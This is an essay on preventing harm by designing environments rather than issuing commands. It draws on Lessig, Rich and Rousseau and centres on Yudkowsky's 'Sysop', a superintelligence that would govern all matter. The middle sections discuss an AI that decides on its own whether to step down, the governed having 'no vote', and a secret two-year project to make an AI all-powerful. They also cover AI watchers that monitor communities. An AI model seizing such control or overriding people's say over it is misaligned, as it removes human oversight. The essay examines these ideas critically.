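# Harm prevention built into the rules of the environment rather than issued as commands

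## How does making a harm impossible differ from forbidding it?

Built-in prevention means arranging an environment so that a harmful act fails when someone attempts it. A command, the more familiar approach, is an instruction that people can disobey, usually with a penalty if they do. A speed limit is a command, while a car that cannot exceed the limit is built-in prevention, as is, in a small way, the lock on a front door. The person, state or machine that sets and maintains the rules of an environment can be called its governor.

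Lawyers have argued for decades about devices that make a harm impossible, mostly in connection with cars and computers. The extreme version comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined the "Sysop", a friendly superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) that would run the Solar System roughly as an operating system runs a computer. A footnote describes someone who dislikes any appearance of interference. This person could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled until they tried to turn it into "a laser aimed at your house", and would then get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky conceded that the picture "sounds like a child's fantasy" and used it only to show that an all-powerful governor need not be meddlesome. It is still a good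 example of making a harm impossible, because the laser doesn't fire even though no officer arrives and no one gives an order.

### Four ways to stop a laser

Suppose the laser can burn through a wall. A governor who wants to protect the neighbour could do so in at least four ways, which leave the laser's owner in very different positions.

| Method | Can the owner still want to do it? | Can the owner try? | Can the owner succeed? | Does anyone judge the case at the time? |
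|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law with a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, and may pay for it later | No; a court may do so afterwards |
| A guard who steps in | Yes | Yes | Only if the guard is slow or willing | Yes, the guard |
| An environment in which the laser does not fire | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody needs to; the governor settled it in advance |
| A change to the owner's mind | No | Nothing prevents it, but it never happens | As above | No case arises |

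The law leaves the owner of the laser the most choice. In *The Death of Law*, William Lucy (2022) describes governing by rules as a process in which regulators announce a position, watch how people respond, and act against those who do not comply. This presupposes that people can understand a rule and decide whether to follow it, so the owner can decide to break it. That is bad for the neighbour whenever the owner is reckless or expects to get away with it, but in rare cases it helps. If the neighbour's house were on fire with the family inside, and cutting a hole in the wall were the quickest way to get them out, the owner could fire the laser and explain the decision to a court later.

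A guard can hear that explanation on the spot and judge the particular laser and house involved. Guards can also be slow, corrupt, or wrong about what they are looking at.

The third way is built-in prevention proper. The law professor Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, studied the version that governments impose, which he called "impossibility structures". For Rich, these structures differ from other measures because they target the conduct rather than the decision. In his shorthand, ordinary law enforcement tells people that they "shouldn't", while an impossibility structure makes it so that they "can't". A camera that catches every driver who runs a red light still works by persuasion, since a driver who accepts the fine can run the light anyway. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes stops the car whatever the driver decides. A steering lock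 works mostly as the camera does, because it deters thieves by making theft more trouble.

Such a structure also applies to everyone, whether or not a court has found them dangerous. When a judge orders a convicted drunk driver to fit a device that keeps the car from starting after a drink, the conviction justifies the restriction. A government that puts the same device in every new car needs a different justification. Rich sees an advantage in treating everyone the same. Police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue, and race or personal animus can influence their choices, whereas a laser that cannot be fired at houses will not fire at them even for the guard's friends. The disadvantage is that a device which fits the crime imperfectly will also block lawful acts. The owner who wants to use the laser to cut a family out of a burning house cannot do so unless the governor planned for that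 case beforehand.

It is only roughly true that nobody judges, because somebody did so earlier, in general terms. The governor's work also continues after the design is in place. Lucy takes the term "technological management" for this style of regulation from another legal scholar, Roger Brownsword. On Brownsword's account, regulators must keep checking whether the system produces the behaviour they want and must repair it when it does not.

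The laser is also a harder case than the lock. A lock stops everyone without a key and does not have to classify anything. An environment that permits lasers but not one aimed at a house needs some way to tell the two apart. If a superintelligence does this by inspecting each case as it comes up, the third way still relies on a guard, though one that is present everywhere and always acts in time.

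The fourth way removes the owner's wish to use the laser, though the laser and the owner's hands still work. Rich's real example is the drugs that some jurisdictions give sexual offenders to remove their urges, and his far-fetched one is a government that medicates the water supply so that citizens stop wanting to commit crimes.

Built-in prevention differs from altering people's minds with a drug in the water, though both keep the neighbour's house safe without sending anyone to prison. An owner whose laser fails to fire can still want to fire it, curse the governor, tell everyone that the rule is stupid, campaign to change it and look for a way round it. An owner whose mind the governor has altered can do none of this about lasers, and may not know there is anything to complain about. The argument that built-in prevention leaves people's minds alone therefore cannot be used to defend the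 drug.

Built-in prevention avoids inquiring into people's thoughts only when its rules concern physical events, so it is less distinct from prohibition than it looks. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* excerpts a newspaper article in which Rich accepts that nobody has a right to commit crimes, but holds that perfect prevention of most offences "threatens our right to be free in our thoughts". He makes an exception for strict-liability offences, where guilt doesn't depend on the offender's state of mind. The reason is presumably that most crimes are partly a matter of intention, so a device built to stop exactly those crimes would have to detect what people intend. A device could enforce a rule that no beam above a certain power may strike a house without any information about intentions, but it would need that information to enforce a rule against malicious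 lasers.

### Lessig's distinction between law and architecture

The best-known statement of the contrast between forbidding and preventing is *The Law of the Horse* (1999), an article by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig about how software governs people online. It sorts the constraints on behaviour into law, social norms, market prices and architecture. Architecture means "the physical world as we find it", including the parts that somebody made that way. Walls limit snooping because people cannot see through them. A highway and a railway line between two neighbourhoods limit how far the residents mix. Online, software constrains people in the same way. For example, a site that requires a password keeps out people who don't have one.

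The governor can often choose which kind of constraint to use. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, takes the theft of car radios. A state could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could tie each radio electronically to one car, so that it stops working when someone removes it. Either might end the thefts, and the first would be barbaric. (The radio is not a pure case of built-in prevention. A thief can still take it, and will merely find that it is useless.)

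Lessig compares law with architecture most fully in an appendix to that book. The kind of law he discusses there is a command backed by a threat, and it has no effect unless police, prosecutors and courts choose to apply it. Architecture, such as a lock, is what he calls "self-executing", meaning that once in place it keeps working until someone stops it.

Lessig's example is the launching of nuclear missiles. In the original design, crews in the silos had to carry out the order to launch, and faced court-martial if they refused. Tests showed that this was unreliable, because each crew member had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to a single button on the President's desk would fix this, but it would also remove the last people who could refuse. Lessig thinks there may be value in keeping them. The same concern applies to the laser, because an environment that protects the neighbour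 without needing anyone's cooperation would carry out a bad rule just as reliably.

The two also differ in timing. Law and norms punish people after they act, while a locked door stops a burglar before he gets in. In the earlier article, Lessig remarks that nobody walks through a brick wall "only to be punished later on". Architecture also works on people who know nothing about it. A secret law could not guide anyone's conduct, but a lock stops a thief who doesn't know it is there. Someone with no interest in burning down houses might live a whole life under the Sysop and never learn that lasers can't be used to do it.

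Lessig adds, however, that these differences may disappear from the point of view of the person being constrained. People who would never break into a neighbour's house do not usually think of trespass law as a penalty they might face later. They feel the limit before they act, much as a child who has once touched a flame feels the limit that fire imposes. For most people, most of the time, the law against lasers and the laser that does not fire have the same effect, but they differ for someone who would have tried to use one.

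### Limits with and without a governor

Lessig's category of architecture includes both the speed of light and the lock on a door. He groups these limits together, whether absolute or not, natural or man-made, because nobody imposes them, "or at least not directly". The grouping is sensible for explaining how limits operate, but it obscures what is in dispute when deciding whether they leave people free, because it ignores whether someone chose the limit, as someone chose the lock.

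Political philosophers say that an agent interferes with a person by removing, replacing or worsening that person's options. A legislature that sets a penalty for firing lasers at houses worsens an option. A guard who stops people from firing removes that option, and a governor who builds an environment where firing is impossible appears to do the same. A landslide that blocks a road also removes options, but it doesn't interfere with anyone in this sense because no agent caused it.

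Domination is a different complaint. It means being subject to another's power to interfere without controlling that power, whether or not it is used. A tenant whose landlord could evict them on a whim is dominated even if the landlord is kind and never evicts anyone. Likewise, an owner who never builds a laser never sees the error message but is still subject to the governor's power.

An impersonal limit, such as a mountain or a winter, does not express anyone's will towards the person it stops. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that people remain free when they depend on things like these, but not when they depend on other people's wills.

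An object can serve someone's aim against particular people even when it looks impersonal. The laser that fails looks impersonal because it fails for everyone, and no one has singled out its owner. Bridges look impersonal too, but according to Lessig, Robert Moses built bridges on Long Island to block buses, which kept African Americans, who depended on public transport, from easily reaching the public beaches.

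In a milder example, passengers on an airline's early Monday flights complained about the wait for their bags, so the airline began parking those planes farther from the baggage claim. By the time the passengers had walked there, their bags had arrived, and they stopped complaining. Lessig worries that cases like Moses's, and indirect ways of governing generally, blur who is responsible. People come to treat limits that somebody designed as if they had been made "by gods, not by Man", so they don't ask anyone to change them.

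Sometimes the public does notice such a limit. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required every new car to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. Rich recounts the outcry, which included charges of "Big Brotherism" and ended with Congress forbidding the regulators to require the device. Drivers saw the device as somebody's decision about them, whereas they accepted a car's need for fuel as part of how engines work.

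Physics already stops people from doing many things they might like to do to their neighbours. No one can walk through the wall of the house next door or set it alight by wishing, and nobody considers these limits tyrannical. If a governor added another limit, so that lasers could not damage houses either, would that limit be any different?

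## How was the Sysop supposed to prevent harm?

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used the word for something a well-meaning superintelligence might turn itself into, which the glossary defines as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The proposal takes up only a few pages of a long document on AI design. Most of the argument about it took place on mailing lists, some of it before the document's formal release in June 2001, and much of the detail comes from those discussions.

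### One system under all matter

The story begins with an AI that is "Friendly", Yudkowsky's term for one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and that improves itself far past human ability. It develops nanotechnology, machines that can rearrange matter at the scale of molecules. It becomes the Sysop, or builds one, and sends tiny machines across the whole Earth. Everyone alive can then upload, moving their minds onto computers, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (there were about six billion people at the time). They can also stay on Earth as they are, perhaps only while they consider the offer.

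From then on the Sysop handles matter much as an operating system handles a computer's disk. A word processor asks the operating system to write to the disk rather than writing to it directly. The operating system checks whether the program has permission, then either does the job or returns an error. Programmers call the set of available requests an API, or application programming interface. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, a mailing-list message, Gordon Worley (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people would own their "computronium" (matter arranged for computing) but control it only through the Sysop's API, and that an attempt to violate someone's rights would produce an error. So the neighbour's house in the laser example needs no force field, because the laser owner's instruction to their own matter fails.

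In a reply in the same thread, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) called this material "SysopMatter". Nearly everything in the Solar System would be made of it, except perhaps unmodified human bodies, and tools made of it would produce more. People would notice it only if they wanted to or if they tried to hurt someone.

By the glossary definition, the Sysop will by default do whatever the inhabitants ask, including making them superintelligent too. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) describes a different system as one option for humanity, an "AI dictator" that keeps the peace by guaranteeing that nobody creates dangerously advanced technology. Under the Sysop, people could have the technology, but certain uses of it wouldn't work.

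Those are the uses that break the "citizenship rules", which the AI would derive from friendliness. Yudkowsky gives three examples of requests that the Sysop would refuse: to kill somebody, to upload and upgrade somebody against their will, and to use more than one's share of the Solar System's resources. The third differs in kind from murder, because refusing it makes the Sysop the enforcer of a property system that it set up itself.

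Yudkowsky's practical reason for wanting property rights was that uploaded people could copy themselves at enormous speed. If the Sysop redivided the Solar System whenever a new person appeared, the copying would leave everyone destitute within seconds. He suggested dividing the matter once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership afterwards. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to provide a minimum endowment, perhaps enough computing power to run that person until the end of the universe. He offered this only to show that the problem could be solved, and it may be a sensible solution. But if someone thought the original division was unjust and tried to act on that, the Sysop would block them with the same error message it would give someone attempting murder.

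Rules against killing and forced upgrades depend on consent, so they can't simply limit beams of light. A homeowner might want the neighbour to burn a hole in the wall, and the Sysop has to know what the homeowner wants to tell that case from an attack. A simple cap on the power of beams would not require that knowledge.

The Sysop also has to decide which programs are people before it can approve anyone's software. In the March 2001 thread, Justin Corwin asked whether the Sysop would return an error if he ran a game theory experiment on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence. Most of them would get hurt, and he would delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky answered that Corwin couldn't run the simulation in enough detail to create actual citizens, and would have to study the question more abstractly. That seems the right answer if the minds are people, but philosophers are far from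 agreeing on how to tell whether a program is a person.

### What would anyone be unable to do?

Corwin was asking for clarification, whereas Worley objected to the whole arrangement. If his nanobots made his computronium, he didn't see why anything else should have a say in what he did with it. He put the choice as living free at the risk of destruction or living safely in a cage, and he preferred the risk. (He added that either would improve on the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.)

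Yudkowsky had a stock reply to this, which he called his Standing Challenge (quoted by Jim Fehlinger, 2001, also in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*). He asked critics to name "one concrete thing that you should be able to do" that a Sysop would prevent. He ruled out intangible answers, such as having nanobots fully under one's own control, and concluded that people would lose no freedom at all.

Two parts of the challenge make it harder to meet than it ought to be. The first is the word "should". Corwin's experiment is a concrete thing that the Sysop would stop, and it fails as a counterexample only because Yudkowsky thinks nobody ought to do it. The second is the ban on intangibles, which excludes Worley's complaint. He minded that somebody else held the final say over every action, not that any particular action was blocked. Such power is very close to what political philosophers mean by domination.

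In *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky (2001) answers people who worried about power as such. He quotes a passage from *Creating Friendly AI* that distinguishes having absolute physical power from exercising absolute social power. He thought critics confused the two because human dictators combine them. An entity with unlimited power that never used it would be "effectively nonexistent to us". The passage defines freedom as the percentage of a person's actions that go ahead without interference. Among humans, the only practical way to raise that percentage is to make sure that nobody is able to interfere, because people evolved to abuse power. A mind without that tendency could have the ability to interfere and still leave everyone alone.

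The argument works on that definition, since an owner who never attacks anyone scores 100%. But someone can dominate others without using their power over them, and the power to stop everything is very large even when unused. The distinction therefore answers the charge of meddling but not the charge of domination.

The same gap appears in an exchange from August 2001. A correspondent who signed as "Reason" told Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, which had published *Creating Friendly AI*, that the Sysop could stop people from dismantling it only by using force on them. In *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, Atkins (2001) replied that any coercion would come from the person who was trying to coerce somebody else. Everyone would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE", except that they couldn't mess with people who didn't want it. This reply works well for murderers but poorly for people who want to be rid of the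 Sysop, since they may not want to coerce anyone. Atkins suggested that they convince the Sysop that its own removal was the friendliest course.

### Why only one system?

Yudkowsky introduced the scenario through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in "polises". Each polis is a computer a few metres across that holds an enormous population and has its own rules. Nothing governs the polises as a group. Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Egan hadn't explained why being free, immortal and rich had made everyone peaceful.

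Yudkowsky thought either attack or defence could have the advantage once technology reached its limits, though he noted that attack had pulled far ahead in the twentieth century, when no shield could survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. He thought a world of independent polises would go wrong in both cases.

Suppose attack is easier than defence, at least when the targets have no superintelligence to protect them. Each new AI founds a polis with its own idea of friendliness. Most of the AIs are good, and a few are bad but keep to themselves. Eventually a bad AI tries to take everything, and it consumes everyone in the Solar System not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

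He gave no figures, but made-up ones can illustrate the point. If each new AI independently has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none of 100 AIs is an aggressor is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 10 AIs that chance is just under 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

Both assumptions behind these numbers are open to doubt. If the AIs share a design and are either all good or all bad, the chance of an aggressor stays at 1% no matter how many there are. A single aggressor might also lose if it is a newcomer facing 99 older AIs that own most of the Solar System and have strong reason to cooperate against it.

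Atkins thought such a balance couldn't last. When minds improve as well as weapons, people are fully safe only if they are as intelligent as the most intelligent person around, because anyone cleverer could invent something they can't stop. Even if everyone were equal, several could gang up on one. Reason thought people would go on protecting themselves from untrustworthy neighbours, as they do now, with more advanced equipment. Neither had much evidence. Reason could point out that people have lived this way throughout history, though few weapons in that history have worked against everybody at once.

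Yudkowsky thought it would be even worse if defence won and every polis were impregnable. The rulers of one polis could then create trillions of people in order to torture them, and nobody outside could stop them. He called this the "hell polis" problem. It is harder to answer than the threat of an aggressor, because stronger defences help against an aggressor but make a hell polis harder to stop.

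A single underlying system deals with both dangers. People could still have something like Egan's polises, in the form of "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that run on top of the real one as a program runs on a computer. Each community could choose its own. If somebody designed a skin that allowed its owner to create a person and abuse them, the system underneath would step in. It would also keep a presence on Earth, even if everyone left there had turned their backs on advanced technology, so that nobody could make an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. (Yudkowsky himself doubted that the future would contain skins. They weren't strange enough.)

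### One governor or many watchers?

Both arguments show that a few rules have to reach everywhere. They don't obviously show that a single mind has to enforce them.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue for dividing the job among many AIs. They don't discuss the Sysop by name, but they criticise Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for planning around one supremely powerful AI with the right goal, which they regard as a "Benevolent Dictator" at best. Following Karl Popper, they hold that political philosophy made progress only when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They would instead have different parties deploy many AIs at the same time, for different purposes, with checks and balances among them. They reason that if designers understand the first powerful AI well enough to give it the right goal,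 they also understand it well enough to stop it from taking over. They add that civilisation already has some experience with superintelligences of a sort, namely states and corporations. That comparison is somewhat too reassuring because, as they acknowledge, such bodies still do some of their thinking at human speed.

For protection against physical attack, Peterson and colleagues adopt the "active shield" proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. This is a network of automatic watchers that also watch one another, enforce rules of voluntary dealing and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctions. They say it would hold "an effective monopoly of force". In daily life it might feel much like the Sysop, and either would presumably stop a laser attack on a house.

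To use made-up numbers again, if a lone governor has a 1% chance of being malicious, everyone faces a 1% chance of living under a malicious governor. In a network of 100 watchers, each with the same 1% chance, at least one is probably malicious. But if nothing happens unless a majority of them agree, 51 have to be malicious at once, and the chance of that is practically zero when the risks are independent. Independence therefore makes the network safe, although it also made an aggressor likely among rival AIs. If the watchers share a flaw, the risk goes back up to 1%, the same as with a lone governor.

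A hell polis is a harder case, because the watchers would need to see inside every community. Peterson and colleagues suggest automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something that everyone agreed beforehand should be reported. As a precedent, they cite a surveillance system started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, which kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. Such monitors could catch the torturers, provided that everyone let them in before communities closed themselves off.

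So shared enforcement could, in principle, do everything the two arguments require, but it would be hard to establish. The network is trustworthy only if all sides switch it on together, and whichever side is ready first may be tempted to attack instead. Even if nobody wants a war, each side has reason to strike first because it fears that another will. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer to this challenge". An AI that got far ahead of everyone else wouldn't face it, since it would have no rivals to fear. The best argument for a single governor may therefore be that it avoids this problem during the transition, which doesn't imply that there should still be one afterward.

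### A prediction that evidence could overturn

Yudkowsky would have had no objection in principle to the network. He considered the Sysop a "subgoal", worth having only for its likely results, and a friendly AI would choose it rather than the AI's programmers. If somebody showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a December 2001 message, Yudkowsky (2001) described the scenario as a prediction rather than a decision. The scenario served to show that the dangers had at least one conceivable solution.

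Yudkowsky used the same idea to answer Fehlinger, who had responded to the Standing Challenge with a worry about time. Fehlinger argued that to head off conspiracies, the Sysop would have to be able to out-think any group of its clients. As they grew more intelligent, it would have to grow too, possibly forever, which would be long enough for something to go wrong. Fehlinger asked what would happen if it got "a little dotty". In a second *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* message that night, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that nobody would program the AI to be a Sysop. It would act as one because it judged that to be best, and under enough pressure it would judge otherwise and stop.

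This makes the Sysop less rigid than Fehlinger feared, though it hardly helps if the AI's judgement is wrong. It also means that any evidence for ending the arrangement has to persuade the Sysop. Those it governs can collect and present the evidence, but they have no vote on the decision.

Some objections to the Sysop aren't about evidence. Yudkowsky lists several statements that, if true, would lead a friendly AI to set up many independent civilisations, and he calls them all factual. One, "No one entity can be trusted with power", could be read as factual, but another, that it is morally unacceptable to impose any single underlying moral rule on everyone, looks like a moral claim. It isn't clear what observation would settle it.

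The last statement on the list is that people who just plain hate Sysops would suffer more frustration than the victims in hell polises. In the footnote to this statement, the one about the laser, Yudkowsky argues that such frustration can be kept low by making the interface transparent for anyone who dislikes the look of interference. This treats hatred of the Sysop as a discomfort that can be relieved by hiding it. People who hate the Sysop because they don't want a master would probably not feel better on learning that they had an invisible one.

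Yudkowsky suspected that much of the hostility to the Sysop came from picturing a person in charge. When the writer Damien Broderick proposed calling it a Custodian or a Steward, Yudkowsky complained that such names brought in human ideas of authority. In Worley's version, the "Unix" scenario, the underlying system has no conscious mind. Yudkowsky found this less plausible but easier for people to accept, because they feel safe with physical rules but expect a mind to boss them around. He thought this fear made sense only with human minds, and that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere in someone's sex life would be as solid a safeguard as physics. He asked what difference it makes, "except to human psychology", whether a mind foresees each violation or the laws of nature rule it out, if either way nobody can hurt anyone without consent.

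### Accidents, and who decides what is safe

A laser aimed at a house has an owner and a victim. Earthquakes don't have owners, and in December 2001 Jeff Bone asked on another mailing list what the Sysop was going to do about them. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, recalled an actuary's estimate that people who never fell ill, aged or met with violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would get them. He added that almost nobody would reach 1,200. (That is a bit too gloomy. If the risk is the same every year and the average is 600, around 14% of people would still be alive at 1,200.)

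Atkins, whose side of the exchange survives in Bone's quotations, argued that a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, by simulating the entire planet if necessary, but would more likely prevent them. If a disaster was unavoidable, the Sysop would tell the people in danger and let them decide what to do. Bone answered that a useful warning has to come early, that early warnings need very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. In case earthquakes were too easy a problem, he suggested other disasters, including a nearby supernova and a particle accelerator experiment that collapses the vacuum of space. He admitted that most items on his list were probably fantasy.

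Atkins replied that nobody had promised perfect safety, and that preventing 99.999% of bad things, or even 10%, was a worthy goal. The aim was "the most perfect universe possible" within the laws of physics. Bone agreed with the goal but doubted that anyone could define a most perfect universe in a way that everyone would accept. He argued that safety always trades off against liberty, as Americans were finding out three months after the September 11 attacks, and that "safe" is "a subjective value judgement". He thought it might be dangerous even to ask a superintelligence to provide safety.

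One of Yudkowsky's short summaries of friendliness was the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which would include deaths from earthquakes. This is a problem for one possible defense of Atkins, that the Sysop only has to stop people from harming each other and can ignore natural hazards.

The narrower job doesn't avoid Bone's difficulty either, as his accelerator example shows. The physicists mean no harm and probably won't do any, but they expose everyone else to a tiny risk that nobody agreed to, as does anyone who drives to the shops. If the citizenship rules forbade all such risks, people could do almost nothing, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. That isn't a purely factual question, however intelligent the decider is. The laser example is persuasive partly because the right setting is obvious in that case.

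Bone still wanted the project to go ahead. Until a better plan came along, he wrote, it was the best shot anyone had.

### A governor that disappears

By 2008 Yudkowsky was describing a gentler kind of superintelligence. Near the end of a long online debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson had suggested that the friendly AI project amounted to declaring total war on the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky responded with a list of his positions, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). When he tried to picture what a good superintelligence would do, he saw it giving the world better rules and then receding until it was as "silent as the laws of Nature once were". It would eventually disappear because nobody needed it any more.

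He gave personal reasons for liking this picture. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf, and he cited research showing that people are happier when they steer their own lives. He also said that he was not allowed to program any of this into an AI, whose values were supposed to come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. As in 2001, he was guessing what the AI would do.

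The guess had changed, though, because Fehlinger's Sysop had to keep growing for as long as its clients did, while this governor leaves. It isn't clear how the two versions fit together, because if an aggressor will eventually appear in any world of independent powers, something still has to stop it after the governor has gone. Perhaps the better rules would work without a mind to enforce them, or perhaps people would have changed so much that nobody wanted to be an aggressor. Yudkowsky didn't say which, though he returned to the comparison with natural law in a later essay, *Free to Optimize*.

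In a comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson granted that Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a very abstract aim that took many people's wishes into account, but objected that it was still Yudkowsky's aim. He said many people would not be grateful to come under the AI's control, and would see the attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to split a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who grabs the whole pie. He said that by Hanson's logic, George Washington was just a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He has a point that it matters what people do with power, but the person who divides the pie fairly has still taken charge of it. Another commenter observed that Washington was an awkward example, because as president he had crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers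 who rejected the new government's demands.

Hanson objects to how the governor would come to power, so the promise that it will later fade away does not answer him. He also meant the talk of war fairly literally. He pointed out that if the AI took two years to become all-powerful and outsiders noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". If the project stayed secret, people would learn about the better rules only when it was too late to refuse them.

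## Why did Rousseau think that dependence on things leaves people free?

Yudkowsky imagined a governor as silent as the laws of nature, a comparison Rousseau had made nearly two and a half centuries earlier in *Emile* (1762). *Emile* is a treatise on education about a tutor and the imaginary boy he raises. Book Two covers the boy's life from when he learns to talk until he is about twelve. Most of it is practical advice about falls, tantrums and cold water, but Rousseau also writes there that his remarks serve to "resolve all the contradictions of the social system".

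Rousseau starts by defining a truly free man as one who "wants only what he can do" and does as he pleases. He thinks people are unhappy because they want more than they can get, and that the cure is to keep wants and powers in balance. For example, being unable to fly does not make people unhappy if they have no wish to fly.

The definition is too broad on its own, because a prisoner who stopped wanting to leave his cell would also count as free. Rousseau needs to distinguish natural obstacles, such as a mountain, from constraints imposed by people, such as a jailer, so he separates two kinds of dependence.

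### Dependence on things and on persons

Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on men, which comes from society. He thought that dependence on things "has no morality", so it does no harm to freedom and produces no vices. Dependence on men is disorderly and produces every vice, corrupting masters as well as slaves. Masters are dependent too. A king may call the people his subjects, but he is subject to his ministers, who are subject to their clerks and mistresses.

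Rousseau's remedy is for societies to replace individual rulers with law, backed by a force that no individual will can resist. If the laws of nations had "the inflexibility of the laws of nature", dependence on persons would turn back into dependence on things. People would recover the independence of natural life and keep the morality that only civil life makes possible.

The passage conflates three claims that need different kinds of support. One is the conceptual claim that a thing cannot wrong anybody because it has no will. A river that floods a field hasn't cheated the farmer, who has nobody to obey, flatter or blame. This is hard to dispute, but it establishes less than Rousseau wants, because the flood may still ruin the farmer.

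Rousseau also made a psychological claim, that people by nature put up with "the necessity of things" but resent being thwarted by somebody's ill will. No child, he says, fights back on hearing "There is none left". He also describes boys who keep playing in the snow, blue with cold and barely able to move their fingers, though they could go in and warm themselves. He thought that if an adult forced them in, they would feel the constraint a hundred times more sharply than the cold. These are anecdotes, but psychologists have since run experiments on the same question.

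Rousseau adds an exception to his remark about the child, who will not rebel "unless he thinks the reply is false", so the child's patience depends on what he believes. If the cook has hidden the last of the cakes and lies well, the child will be as patient as if the cupboard were empty. People can also see ill will where there is none. Rousseau mentions spoiled children so used to getting their way that they take every refusal as an act of rebellion. One of them beats the table, and another whips the sea (probably an allusion to the Persian king Xerxes, who is said to have done so). Patience therefore shows only that someone sees no ill will, though there may be some.

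Rousseau's last claim, that law can take on the character of necessity, is political. He states it conditionally, and it is the doubtful part. Laws have authors, who could have decided otherwise. Making a law impossible to resist does not change that, just as a dungeon wall is impossible to resist but still imposes someone's will. Rousseau needs a way for people to make laws without imposing one person's will on another, which he tried to find in *The Social Contract*. The tutor in *Emile* gets a similar effect by simpler means.

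### Preventing without forbidding

Rousseau thought that giving orders ruins children. He writes out a conversation to which he thinks nearly all moral lessons for children can be reduced. The master says that something is wrong, and when the child asks what "wrong" means, he answers that it means what adults forbid. When the master threatens punishment, the child plans to do the forbidden thing when nobody is looking, then to hide, and then to lie. The master replies that lying is wrong, and the conversation starts again. A command gives the child a reason to deceive whoever enforces it, so the master has to keep watch.

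The tutor therefore gives no commands. He doesn't forbid what the boy should not do, because "it suffices to prevent him from doing it". This is close to Rich's contrast between "shouldn't" and "can't". The boy meets only physical obstacles, or penalties that follow from the act itself. He doesn't learn the words "obey" and "duty", but he hears a great deal about strength and necessity. When the tutor refuses something, he gives no reasons and never changes his mind. The refusal should be like "a wall of bronze", which the boy may throw himself against five or six times before giving up. If the tutor sometimes gave in to tears, the boy would learn that the refusal depended on the tutor's will and that he could influence it.

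Some of this is ordinary childproofing. The boy's room has plain, solid furniture and no mirrors or china, so he can play as roughly as he likes. If he breaks something useful, Rousseau blames the adult who left it within reach, and advises acting as if it had broken by itself. This is hard to object to, because the boy loses nothing he needs and nobody has to deceive him.

The tutor's response to broken windows is less innocent. When a destructive child breaks his bedroom windows, the tutor lets the wind blow in night and day, and the cold is a real consequence of the broken glass. But if the child breaks the windows again after they are repaired, the tutor calmly says that they belong to him and shuts the child in a dark, windowless room. A servant hears the child begging to get out, says that he too has windows to protect, and leaves. After several hours, someone suggests that the child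 offer never to break windows again in return for his freedom. The tutor accepts at once and asks why the child didn't think of it sooner.

Locking the child in a room for breaking a window is a punishment, not a physical consequence of the breakage. The tutor also scripts both sides of the negotiation that follows. Rousseau more or less admits this when he remarks that the child has now entered the moral world, where people make promises and break them.

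A little earlier, Rousseau gives the general rule that a tutor should guide a child only by "the laws of the possible and the impossible". The child doesn't know the limits of either, so the tutor can widen or narrow them around him at will. But the necessity that was supposed to leave people free came from the laws of nature, which no human force could change. The tutor controls the necessity the boy faces, and the boy is too young to tell it from nature.

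### The pupil who thinks he is master

A tutor needs a great deal of power to work this way. Rousseau says that the tutor will not be master of the child unless he is "the master of all that surrounds him". This is one reason Rousseau has Emile raised in a village, where the tutor can make himself useful to everyone and the neighbours will behave in front of the boy as the tutor wants.

Later in the book, Rousseau says that the tutor should let the pupil always think he is the master, while the tutor really is. He writes that there is "no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of liberty", because it captures the will itself. The boy should do only what he wants, but he should want only what his tutor wants him to want and never take a step that the tutor has not foreseen.

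The deception is sometimes mild. Rousseau lets Emile drink cold water in winter even when he is hot from exercise, but tells the tutor to take the boy to water some distance away so that he cools down on the walk. The tutor should hide this precaution, because Rousseau would rather Emile fell ill now and then than thought about his health all the time. The airline that parked its planes farther from the baggage claim used a similar trick.

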